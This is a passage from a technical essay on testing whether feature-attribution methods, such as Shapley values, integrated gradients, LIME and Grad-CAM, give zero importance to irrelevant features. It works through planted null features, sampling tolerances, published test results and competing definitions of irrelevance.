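*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines a weaker requirement, Sensitivity(b), under which a variable should always score zero if the function doesn't depend on it. A feature that the model never uses is null in every comparison, so any method that gives null features zero also satisfies Sensitivity(b). The reverse isn't true, because integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity(b) but can give null features nonzero scores. Its scores also depend on the model's outputs between the replacement values and the real ones. For f = x1·(1 − x1)·x2 at (1,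 1), with zero as the replacement value, the output is 0 for every combination of present and missing features, so both features are null. Integrated gradients still gives them −1/6 and 1/6, because the output rises above 0 between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Labreuche and Fossier exclude such methods with a separate axiom, under which an attribute's influence may depend only on the scores of inputs that take each attribute's value from either x or y. They point out that some attributes have no values in between, which is a good reason to apply the axiom to a yes-or-no column but a weaker one for a temperature, which can take intermediate values.

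SHAP's "missingness" is a different condition, which requires features absent from the input to score zero, such as a word that doesn't occur in the sentence. Lundberg and Lee define it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using a list of ones and zeros to mark which features are present. An explanation can satisfy missingness and still give credit to a feature that is present but that the model ignores, such as the applicant's income. Missingness is also easy to satisfy, and Lundberg and Lee note that the earlier additive methods they discuss already did so. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that LIME, though an additive method, lacks the four Shapley properties.

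Other authors use the same names differently. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) calls the null-player condition "missingness". In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), a "dummy" is a null player, while in *Dimensions of Power* (2026) a dummy player receives a non-zero constant. A tester should check the formula when reading that a method satisfies one of these properties.

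### Why one deletion isn't enough

In a model with n features, a feature has to pass 2^(n−1) comparisons to be null, one for each set of the other features. That is 8 comparisons for the lender's model and 524,288 for a model with 20 features. A single deletion makes only the comparison in which all the other features are present. If the output changes, the feature isn't null, but if it doesn't change, the feature may still matter when some of the others are absent.

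In the OR model, each input has a Shapley value of 0.5. That score doesn't violate the null-attribute property, but a tester who used single deletions to run the check that Nauta and colleagues describe would count it as an error.

If there are too many combinations to run, sampling random orders of adding the features is better than sampling random sets of features. Suppose the model is an OR of ten features that are all 1. Feature 1 affects the output only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one of the 512 possible sets of those nine. A sample of 300 random sets would miss this effect 56% of the time. In a random order, feature 1 comes first one time in ten, so 30 random orders would miss the effect only 4% of the time.

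### An index that breaks the property

Labreuche and Fossier give an example with two criteria. If an option's marks on them are u1 and u2, its overall score is

U = (u1 + min(u1, u2))/2.

Option x has marks of 0.3 and 0.9, and option y has marks of 1 and 0.9. Their overall scores are 0.3 and 0.95, so an explanation has to account for a rise of 0.65. Criterion 2 has the same mark in both options, so it is null.

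An older index called compellingness multiplies each mark by its local weight, the rate at which the overall score U rises with that mark, and then takes the absolute difference between the two options. For option x, the smaller mark is u1, so U equals u1 and the weights are 1 and 0. For option y, the smaller mark is u2, so U equals (u1 + u2)/2 and both weights are 0.5.

| | Weight × mark for x | Weight × mark for y | Compellingness | Labreuche and Fossier's index |
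|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Criterion 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Compellingness gives the null criterion more than twice as much credit as the criterion that caused the whole rise. The local weight of criterion 2 changed only because the mark on criterion 1 overtook the mark on criterion 2. The two compellingness values sum to 0.65, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. A single-deletion test would, because replacing y's marks with x's one at a time changes the output by 0.65 and 0. Labreuche and Fossier's index also gives 0.65 and 0. It equals the Shapley value when, as here, the criteria aren't arranged in a hierarchy.

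Compellingness is also unstable. For options with marks of (0.3, 1) and (0.9, 1), which are close to the original ones, it gives 0.6 and 0, as Labreuche and Fossier's index does. A local weight times a mark is gradient times input, so the same problem can arise in machine learning when someone explains the difference between two predictions by subtracting one set of gradient-times-input scores from the other.

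### Planting null features

Since proving that an existing feature is null can take so many runs, testers usually create null features themselves.

1. Add features that the model can't use. For a table, add a column and a few lines of code that drop it before the model runs. For a neural network, set every weight that leads from a chosen feature to zero, or disconnect a region of the image. Another option is to train the model on only some of the columns and then explain it as if it had all of them.
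2. Give the null features realistic values. A new column could contain a shuffled copy of a real one. A column of zeros is a poor choice, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing and many methods will pass automatically.
3. Overwrite each null feature with several different values and confirm that the output stays the same.
4. Compute the importance scores. If the method involves chance, repeat this with different random seeds.
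5. Apply a tolerance chosen in advance, and count both the null features with non-zero scores and the useful features with zero scores.

Dropping an added column leaves the original model intact, while zeroing weights or retraining produces a different model. The tester can also check whether adding the column changes the real features' scores. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* proves that adding null players leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged, so if the scores change, the software isn't computing exact Shapley values.

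If a model ignores an added column, its gradient with respect to that column is zero everywhere, so raw gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give the column a score of zero. For these methods, passing the test shows only that the software works. The test is more informative for methods that estimate scores from random samples or combine information from different parts of an image.

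### Exact and approximate zeros

Whether a Shapley-based method scores a null feature exactly zero depends on how it estimates the Shapley value. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes the two main ways to estimate it.

Shapley sampling draws random orders of the features. For each order, it takes the set S of features that come before feature i and records v(S with i) − v(S). The estimate is the average of these differences. If feature i is null, every difference is zero, so the estimate is exactly zero even after a single order. This holds only if the software uses the same replacement values for the other features when it computes v(S with i) and v(S), because new random draws can make the two differ even when feature i is null.

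KernelSHAP draws random sets of features, runs the model on each, and fits an additive model to all the outputs at once. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value and a third feature that the formula doesn't use, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Suppose KernelSHAP draws the sets {1}, {2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, for which the outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 0. If the scores have to add up to 1, the best fit is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the unused feature scores 0.2 instead of 0.

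A null feature can get a nonzero score because an additive model can't reproduce a product. The fit leaves errors, and in a small sample these can correlate by chance with the presence of the null feature. When the sample includes all six sets other than the empty and full ones, the fit gives the correct scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the model being explained is additive, the fit leaves no errors, and the null feature scores zero once the sample has enough sets to determine the scores. LIME also relies on such a fit and has the same weakness.

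Pairing each set with the set of features it leaves out helps a lot. In the example, the pairs {1} with {2, 3} and {2} with {1, 3} are enough to give scores of exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that paired sampling gives exact scores whenever the model has no interactions among more than two features. With larger interactions, KernelSHAP can again give a null feature a non-zero score.

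*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes a similar problem in methods that hide random parts of an image, which credit a high output to every area visible at the time, including areas that contributed nothing. Random sampling makes this effect unavoidable, but it shrinks as the number of samples grows. Also, if a method scores an area by the average output over the images in which it was visible, an irrelevant area gets the overall average, not zero, so the tester should subtract that average before checking for zero.

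### Setting a tolerance

A score that should be exactly zero may come out slightly above or below zero because computers round their results. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so for outputs near 1, a score of 0.0000001 may be only rounding error. Running the model on the same input in batches of different sizes shows how large these errors are.

Sampling noise is usually much larger. *Shapley Values* proves that with many samples the errors of both KernelSHAP and the permutation method approximately follow a normal distribution, so about 5% of null features will score more than two standard deviations from zero by chance. With 100 planted columns, that is about five false alarms, so a limit of three standard deviations is better. The standard deviation should come from the spread between repeated runs. If the tester based it on how far the null features' scores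 are from zero, a method that always gave them too much credit would pass.

Suppose 20 runs give a planted column an average score of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05/√20, or about 0.011, so the average is less than two standard errors from zero and could easily be noise. An average of 0.06 would be more than five standard errors away. Quadrupling the number of samples also separates noise from systematic error, because it should halve the noise but leave a systematic error about the same.

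People who use explanations usually see the result of one run, so the noise matters to them even if it averages out. A limit relative to the largest score, such as 1%, is more useful for them. The faulty explanation of the lender's model gives income a score of 0.5 when the largest score is 3, which is 17% and well over the limit.

### Counting errors in both directions

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez count mistakes with the measure they call non-sensitivity,

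|A0 △ X0|.

A0 is the set of features that score zero, and X0 is the set of features the model doesn't depend on. The triangle denotes the features in one set but not the other, and the vertical bars count them. For the lender's model, X0 contains only income. The faulty explanation gives no feature a score of zero, so its non-sensitivity is 1. Adding one to every correct score gives 4, 3, 0 and 1. This puts existing debts in A0 instead of income, so the non-sensitivity is 2. On the Park function, random scores also had a non-sensitivity of 2, while the three gradient methods had 0.

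The formula for X0 doesn't quite match that description. It varies only one feature at a time, so it also includes features that matter to the model but have no effect when changed alone. In the OR model at (1, 1), both inputs would be in X0, and their Shapley values of 0.5 each would count as two errors. The tester can avoid this problem by using planted null features for X0 and counting only those and features known to matter.

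Reporting the two kinds of error separately is also better, because a zero score for a feature that matters isn't always a mistake. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with zero as the replacement value. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit and x2 none, because x1 is smaller than x2 all along the path from zero to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

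Shapley values can also be zero for a feature that matters. In f = 0.5·x1 + x2 − x1·x2 at (1, 1), adding x1 raises the output by 0.5 if x2 is missing and lowers it by 0.5 if x2 is present, so the average is zero. Dropping a column because of its low score can therefore be unsafe. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) studies when small scores averaged over a dataset justify dropping a column.

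### Null patches generated by the model

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on a network trained to classify photographs. They started with an image of random noise and used the network to design two patches. The first patch raised the output for class A. The second raised the output for class B, and the optimisation penalised any effect it had on the output for class A, whether or not the first patch was present. A null attribute has no effect on the output whichever other features are present, so with only two features, these are the only two cases to check. The researchers generated 1,000 such images and used each method to explain the output for class A.

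They also ran two related experiments. In the first, the image had a single patch that supported one class and was null for another, and they compared the explanations for the two classes. In the second, either of two patches was enough to produce the output, as in the OR model, and they measured the correlation between the patches' scores. The table shows seven of the methods.

| Method | Null patch next to a real one (lower is better) | Null patch alone (lower is better) | Two redundant patches (higher is better) |
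|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Raw gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. It did best when a real patch was available, but it highlighted the null patch when that was the only one in the image. With two redundant patches, it tended to highlight only one. A method can therefore avoid null features by selecting very little, so missing real features matters as well as highlighting null ones.

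Khakzar and colleagues describe the figures in the first column as the null patch's share of all the scores, but the column includes 1.03, and a share of non-negative scores can't exceed 1. The figures look more like the null patch's total divided by the real patch's total. If so, FullGrad and DeepSHAP gave both patches about the same total score. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values, which are zero for null features, so the approximation would not have preserved that property here.

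These figures may overstate the faults of the gradient methods. A patch can be null as a whole while its pixels matter individually. For example, in f = x1 − x2 at (1, 1), removing both features together changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 1. The optimisation also controlled only what happened when a patch was completely present or absent, whereas a raw gradient measures the effect of a very small change. And a patch that is null compared with noise may not be null compared with black, the usual replacement value for integrated gradients on images. *Null importance* (2026) argues that a method should be judged against the kind of null it is meant to detect. On that view, the raw gradient's 0.835 shows that it doesn't detect patches that can be removed without effect, but it doesn't show that the gradient measures small changes badly.

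The results also depended on which layer of the network the explanation used. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored about 0.45 on the last of four layers and 0.83 on the first. IBA, which adds noise to the network's internal signals to identify which ones are needed for the prediction, scored 0.21 on the last layer and 0.32 on the first.

### Part of the image that the model can't see

Grad-CAM did well on the generated patches but failed a stricter test by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They built a network that can't use the bottom of a photograph. Its convolutional layers produce maps of 14 by 14 positions, and a further layer combines these into a prediction. They permanently set to zero all the weights that this layer applies to the bottom nine rows of each map. This guarantees that the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 rows,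 or 24% of the image, can't affect the output, whereas optimisation doesn't guarantee that for a generated patch.

The network still worked well. Its first guess was right for 66.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network with no weights zeroed.

They then made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. One set combined pieces of real photographs, and an image generator produced the other. The table shows how strongly eight methods highlighted the invisible part. The measure is the square root of the sum of squared scores in that part, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole image.

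| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These figures aren't percentages of the total importance. A map with the same score everywhere would get 49, because the square root of 54/224 is 0.49. Most methods did clearly better, but EigenCAM did slightly worse.

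Grad-CAM fails because it gives each internal map a single weight, the average of the gradients at all its positions. Suppose a map has only two positions, with activations of 1 at the top and 2 at the bottom, and the model multiplies the top one by 4 and ignores the bottom one. The gradients are 4 and 0, which average 2, so Grad-CAM gives the top position a score of 2 and the ignored bottom position a score of 4. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead, which gives the correct scores of 4 and 0.

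Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM on average gives a positive score to any area with some content, whether or not the network can use it. An earlier paper, *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021), showed the same failure with a model that ignored the left half of an image. Methods based on Shapley values and integrated gradients correctly gave that half a score of zero.

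The two experiments probably gave different results for Grad-CAM because their null features differed. Khakzar and colleagues' null patch resembled another class, so it would mostly activate internal maps with little weight for the class being explained. Taimeskhanov and colleagues put the same kind of animal in both parts of the image, so both parts activated the same maps and Grad-CAM assigned importance to both. A tester should therefore include null features that look like the features the model uses.

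HiResCAM's result was perfect on the invisible part of the image, but it gave zero to the bottom 61% of the image when only 24% was invisible. The zeroed rows of the internal map cover more of the photograph than the invisible part because convolutions spread information from some of the pixels in the area they cover into rows that the model still uses. A test of only the invisible part would miss this mistake.

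### Unused columns and other recent tests

In *GLEAMS*, Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) trained models on some of a table's columns and counted how many of those columns each method ranked at the top. If the model used six columns, they looked at the six highest absolute scores.

| Data and model | Columns used | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, boosted trees | 6 | 100% | 89% |
| Wine, neural network | 6 | 87% | 80% |
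| House prices, boosted trees | 10 | 99% | 85% |
| House prices, neural network | 10 | 69% | 74% |

If every unused column had scored exactly zero, a used column could have missed the top group only by also scoring zero. The lower figures therefore suggest that some unused columns got credit. Visani and colleagues limited SHAP to 500 combinations of features to save time, so sampling noise may partly explain this. The test is also lenient, because it doesn't count an unused column's non-zero score as an error if the column ranks below the used ones.

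Testers can also add a constant to the input data in a way that doesn't affect the model's predictions, and check whether the scores change. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues did this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) and found that many methods then gave misleading scores. For example, f = 2x gives 6 at x = 3. If someone adds 1 to all the data and changes the model to 2(x − 1), the input becomes 4 and the output is still 6, but gradient times input rises from 6 to 8. Moving the replacement value from 0 to 1 along with the data would bring the score back to 6.

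*Feature salience* (2026) compares explanations of images with and without a watermark, and of darker and brighter versions of the same images. It covers two baselines that don't use the model and five methods, including integrated gradients. It concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task. This doesn't test the null-attribute property, because a model may react to a watermark that carries no information about the right answer, and a non-zero score for the watermark would then be correct.

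## What counts as irrelevant when features are correlated

The planted features in the previous section were irrelevant in the sense that the model couldn't use them. In real data, features are usually correlated, so a feature can carry information about the outcome even if the model doesn't use it. The model's predictions can also depend on a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself. Whether either kind of feature should score zero depends on how "irrelevant" is defined.

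### Five meanings

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye distinguish several ways a feature can be irrelevant to an outcome Y, such as whether a borrower repays.

- Unused by the model: changing the feature never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have.
- Uninformative on its own: knowing the feature reveals nothing about Y, so I(X_i; Y) = 0.
- Uninformative given the others: the feature reveals nothing about Y to someone who already knows all the other features, so I(X_i; Y | the others) = 0.
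- Unnecessary for prediction: within a chosen family of models, the best one without the feature makes errors no larger than the best one with it.
- Without causal effect: setting the feature to a different value wouldn't change the distribution of Y.

A feature can be irrelevant in the sense that the model doesn't use it, and a tester can establish this without knowing any true outcomes. The other four meanings of "irrelevant" concern the outcome itself.

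A feature can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another, as two small examples show. In the first, two fair coins are tossed and Y is 1 if they land differently and 0 otherwise. Either coin alone gives no information about Y, but it determines Y once the other coin is known. In the second, x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the model computes ½x1 + ½x2. Each feature is uninformative given the other, yet the model uses both. If both equal 2, replacing either with zero lowers the output by 1, while replacing it with the value implied by the other changes nothing.

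Whether a feature is necessary for prediction depends on the family of models. If Y = x1² and x2 = x1², then x2 adds no information beyond x1, but a linear model can't predict Y properly without it. A feature can also have a causal effect on Y without adding information about it. If X affects Y only through M, then X adds no information about Y once M is known, even though changing X would change Y.

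Under certain conditions, some meanings of "irrelevant" agree. If an experimenter assigns a feature at random, it is uninformative on its own exactly when it has no causal effect. If the outcome Y is an exact, sufficiently smooth function of the features and no feature is predictable from the rest, the function ignores a feature exactly when that feature is uninformative given the others. The second result applies to the function that produces Y, but a trained model may ignore a feature that matters or use one that doesn't.

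### A feature the model ignores

Suppose a model computes f = x1 and ignores x2. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1).

The Shapley values depend on whether missing features are sampled independently or conditionally on the features that remain. With independent sampling, a missing feature averages 0 here. With conditional sampling, a missing x1 averages 0.8 when x2 is 1.

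| Features present | Output, conditional filling | Output, independent filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional filling, x2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. That leaves 0.6 for x1. With independent filling, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 1.

Deleting x2 alone doesn't change the output with either filling, because the model doesn't use x2. A tester who expects features with no effect to score zero would therefore count the 0.4 as an error.

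Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a feature the model doesn't refer to should score zero. They warn that a nonzero score could lead someone checking a model for fairness to conclude that it depends on a feature it never uses. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression on data from 442 patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but conditional filling gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

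They also found that conditional filling gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does, if it uses only patients who match exactly and every value in the data is unique. Knowing any one feature is then enough to identify the patient. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores depend on how near the matches have to be.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach the same conclusion from the theory of causation. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a person's income, from the number entered into the program. Only the entered numbers cause the program's output. Changing one leaves the others unchanged, which is what independent filling simulates. Conditional filling instead treats the entered number as evidence about the others.

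A feature that the model ignores can have a non-zero Shapley value, even though Shapley values are guaranteed to be zero for null players. The guarantee applies to the table of outputs, v(S), and not directly to the model. In the conditional column above, adding x2 to the empty set raises the output from 0 to 0.8, so x2 isn't a null player there.

### The case for conditional filling

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend conditional filling because it evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. Two models that give the same outputs for all realistic inputs then get the same explanation, even if their formulas differ. Covert and colleagues also favour it in principle, arguing that it is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the axioms of probability.

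Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex, a sensitive feature. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Sex scored zero in the new network with independent filling, but the two networks had similar explanations with conditional filling.

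The zero is right about the network's use of that input, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the predictions no longer differed between men and women. Conditional filling avoids that mistake but makes another possible. In the example with f = x1, x2 gets 0.4 whether the designers chose x1 as a stand-in for x2 or had a good reason to use x1 itself, so a reader can't tell from the score which is the case. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) also points out that a tester can look for stand-ins by checking the correlations directly.

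In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features. In ordinary examples all 20 agreed, apart from some noise, and in outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. After training a model that spotted the outliers perfectly, they counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't get the five highest scores. Independent filling gave wrong explanations for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling made far fewer errors.

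They call the errors unambiguous, but their standard of correctness comes from how they generated the data. Mixing values from different examples creates new outliers, and the model responds to them. An explanation that includes those responses may describe the model accurately and still be useless for finding what was odd about the original example.

The unrealistic inputs that independent filling creates can distort the scores of features the model uses, but not those of null attributes. If the model ignores a feature, changing that feature has no effect even on an unrealistic input, so independent filling gives it a score of exactly zero as long as the other replacement values stay the same. I therefore think independent filling is the right choice for checking whether unused features score zero, even where conditional filling is better for other purposes.

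*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise: a feature must score zero only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data varies with it. This rule allows the score of 0.4 for x2 because the density varies with x2. But the density varies with any normally distributed feature, even one independent of everything else, so the rule would rarely require a zero.

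### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between independent and conditional filling should depend on what people want to know. Independent filling makes scores "true to the model", while conditional filling makes them "true to the data".

They illustrate a score that is true to the data with a linear model that predicts whether someone will die within five years. They trained the model on health survey data without body mass index (BMI). With conditional filling, BMI still got credit because it correlates with features the model uses, such as waist measurement.

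They then tested each filling on a task they expected it to suit. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting from the top. Following the ranking from independent filling lowered the predicted log-odds of default much more. This was almost bound to happen, because the model is linear in the log-odds, so its Shapley values with independent filling are exactly the output changes from setting each feature to its mean.

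For the other task, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A linear model trained to use few genes tends to use only one from each correlated group, and it may be the wrong one. Conditional filling spread the credit over the group and found more of the 40. Independent filling also spread the credit better with a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. Changing the model may therefore help someone looking for genes as much as changing the explanation.

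Conditional scores also don't show what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in missing features according to what causes what. In the example with f = x1, if x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.8, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, setting x2 has no effect on x1, and the scores are 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.8 in all three cases, so the data alone can't show which scores are right.

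### A feature unrelated to the outcome

In the second case, the model uses a feature that says nothing about the outcome. Suppose that an instrument records a signal plus some noise, and a second instrument records only the noise:

x1 = signal + noise, x2 = noise.

The feature x1 is the signal plus noise, x2 is the noise alone, and the outcome to predict is the signal. The model f = x1 − x2 therefore predicts it perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. Replacing x1 with zero lowers the output by 3, to −2, and replacing x2 with zero raises it by 2, to 3.

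Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

Haufe and colleagues object to explanations that give credit to suppressors. They want a non-zero score to imply that the feature is statistically associated with the outcome, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Without this property, age could score highly when it is only a suppressor, and a doctor who sees the score may reject a good model, or a scientist may look for a link between age and the disease. A regulator who sees a high score for a protected attribute may conclude that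 the model discriminates by it, when the model is subtracting its influence from other features.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the importance scores for a slightly more general version of this problem. Raw gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, and Shapley values with either filling all assigned importance to the suppressor. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

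They found the same problem in tests that remove features. Without x2, the model's output is the signal plus the noise, so its predictions get worse, and any explanation that scored x2 highly does well on the test. They conclude that such tests can't establish correctness as they define it.

A few methods, including Pattern, gave the suppressor a score of zero. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The table compares Pattern's scores with those of other methods in both cases. The values for the second case assume that the signal and noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 4, respectively.

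| Score for (x1, x2) | f = x1, features correlated | f = x1 − x2, x2 is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Output change, replacing with zero | (1, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Shapley value, independent filling | (1, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Shapley value, conditional filling | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Pattern | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

The pattern gives zero to the noise but 0.8 to a feature that the model ignores. The output changes give credit to the noise and zero to the ignored feature. Conditional filling gives x2 credit in both cases, so it satisfies neither those who want unused features to score zero nor those who want uninformative features to score zero.

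The score of −2 correctly describes the model, because entering 0 instead of 2 for x2 raises the output by 2. It does not describe the effect of the noise itself. If the noise had been 0, x1 would have been 1 instead of 3 and the output would still have been 1. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between the world and the program's inputs therefore answers part of the objection. An explanation of the model should give x2 a large score, but its reader needs to know that the score concerns the model's inputs.

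The rest of the objection still holds, because people do read importance scores as information about the world. *Feature salience* gives the example of a watermark that a model uses only to cancel unwanted variation in an image. The watermark may score highly, just as it would if the model had learned to use it as a shortcut to the answer, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) also judge explanations by whether they highlight informative features, but they accept that this is only one goal and not necessarily every method's main purpose.

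### How the meaning changes the verdict on a method

Raskutti and colleagues used simulations to show how much the definition of "irrelevant" matters. They generated data in ten ways, each with 18 features, 12 of which had nothing to do with the outcome. They computed each method's scores once, then measured what share of the total went to irrelevant features under each definition. For most methods that need a model, they used the true formula to avoid errors from a badly trained model.

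In one dataset, each useful feature had a closely correlated companion that the formula didn't use. Scoring features by their correlation with the outcome gave the companions a lot of credit, which is wrong under every meaning of "irrelevant" except "uninformative on its own". Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial imitation of it, gave the companions almost no credit and separated them more clearly from the useful features as the amount of data grew.

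In another case, the formula used the average of two nearly identical features. Integrated gradients scored both as important, which is right if importance means being used in the formula but wrong if it means adding information the other features lack. A method that retrained the model without each feature in turn scored both low, because either could replace the other. Raskutti and colleagues class one feature of each pair as having no causal effect, which looks like a mistake, because both appear in the formula that generates the outcome.

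They found similar disagreements in data from 461 breast tumours, where a model used 300 molecular measurements to predict the type of cancer. Integrated gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the predicted probability changed sharply with its level, but the knockoff method gave no evidence that it added information to the other measurements. A variant of the Shapley value that uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average scored all 300 measurements zero. Most of them had a close substitute, with a median correlation of 0.72 between a measurement and its nearest match.

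### Irrelevance in logic

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva also criticise Shapley values, but they use a definition of relevance from formal logic. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) cites several papers they wrote on this with Olivier Létoffé. The problem they raise can occur without correlated features.

A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any member is left out. A feature is logically irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

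A model has two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the output is 1. If x1 is 0, the output is 0 when x2 is 1 and 4 when x2 is 0. At (1, 1), keeping only x1 guarantees an output of 1, but keeping only x2 does not, so {x1} is the only minimal sufficient set and x2 is logically irrelevant.

To compute the Shapley values, we set each unknown feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 1.5 with neither feature known, 1 with x1 known, 0.5 with x2 known, and 1 with both known. Adding x1 lowers the output by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The Shapley value of x2 is −0.5. The Shapley values therefore attribute the entire difference from the average output to x2, which is logically irrelevant, even though x1 guarantees the output.

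Single deletion does better here. With the same filling, the output changes are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. A logically irrelevant feature always has an output change of zero, because some minimal sufficient set excludes it and the features in that set guarantee the output when only the irrelevant feature changes. A logically relevant feature can also have an output change of zero. In the OR model at (1, 1), removing either feature alone has no effect, but each is sufficient by itself, so both are logically relevant.

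A logically irrelevant feature is also not necessarily a null attribute. In this example, if x1 is missing and replaced with 0, changing x2 from 1 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 4. But a feature the model never uses is always logically irrelevant.

One reply is that Shapley values measure something different from logical relevance. Someone who learns that x2 is 1 without knowing x1 should lower their estimate of the output from 1.5 to 0.5, and the Shapley value of −0.5 includes that change. This is a reason to accept the score for x2, but it still isn't safe to read the zero for x1 as "x1 doesn't matter".

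Another reply is to keep the Shapley formula but change the value function v, so that v(S) is 1 if the set S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The scores in the example become 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Logically irrelevant features then always score zero and relevant ones always score above zero, because adding a feature cannot make a sufficient set insufficient.

One limit of the logical definition is that a guarantee has to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones such as the 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The definition also suits classifiers better than models that predict a quantity. If the output is an exact price, even a feature that moves it by a penny may be needed to guarantee that price.

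### Stating which meaning the test covers

Before running the test, the tester should write down what a score of zero is supposed to mean, and choose the check to match.

| A score of zero should mean | A suitable check |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the feature | Plant unused features, or replace the feature independently while varying which others are present |
| The feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the output | Replace it with values sampled given all the others |
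| The feature says nothing about the outcome on its own | Use data with known informative features, or measure its association with the true outcome |
| Models can predict as well without it | Retrain without the feature and compare the errors |
| Changing it wouldn't change the outcome | Run an experiment, or use a well-supported causal model |
| It isn't needed to guarantee the output | Search for minimal sufficient sets |

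The report should also state which filling the explanation itself used. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in computing Shapley values. Software may not make it obvious.

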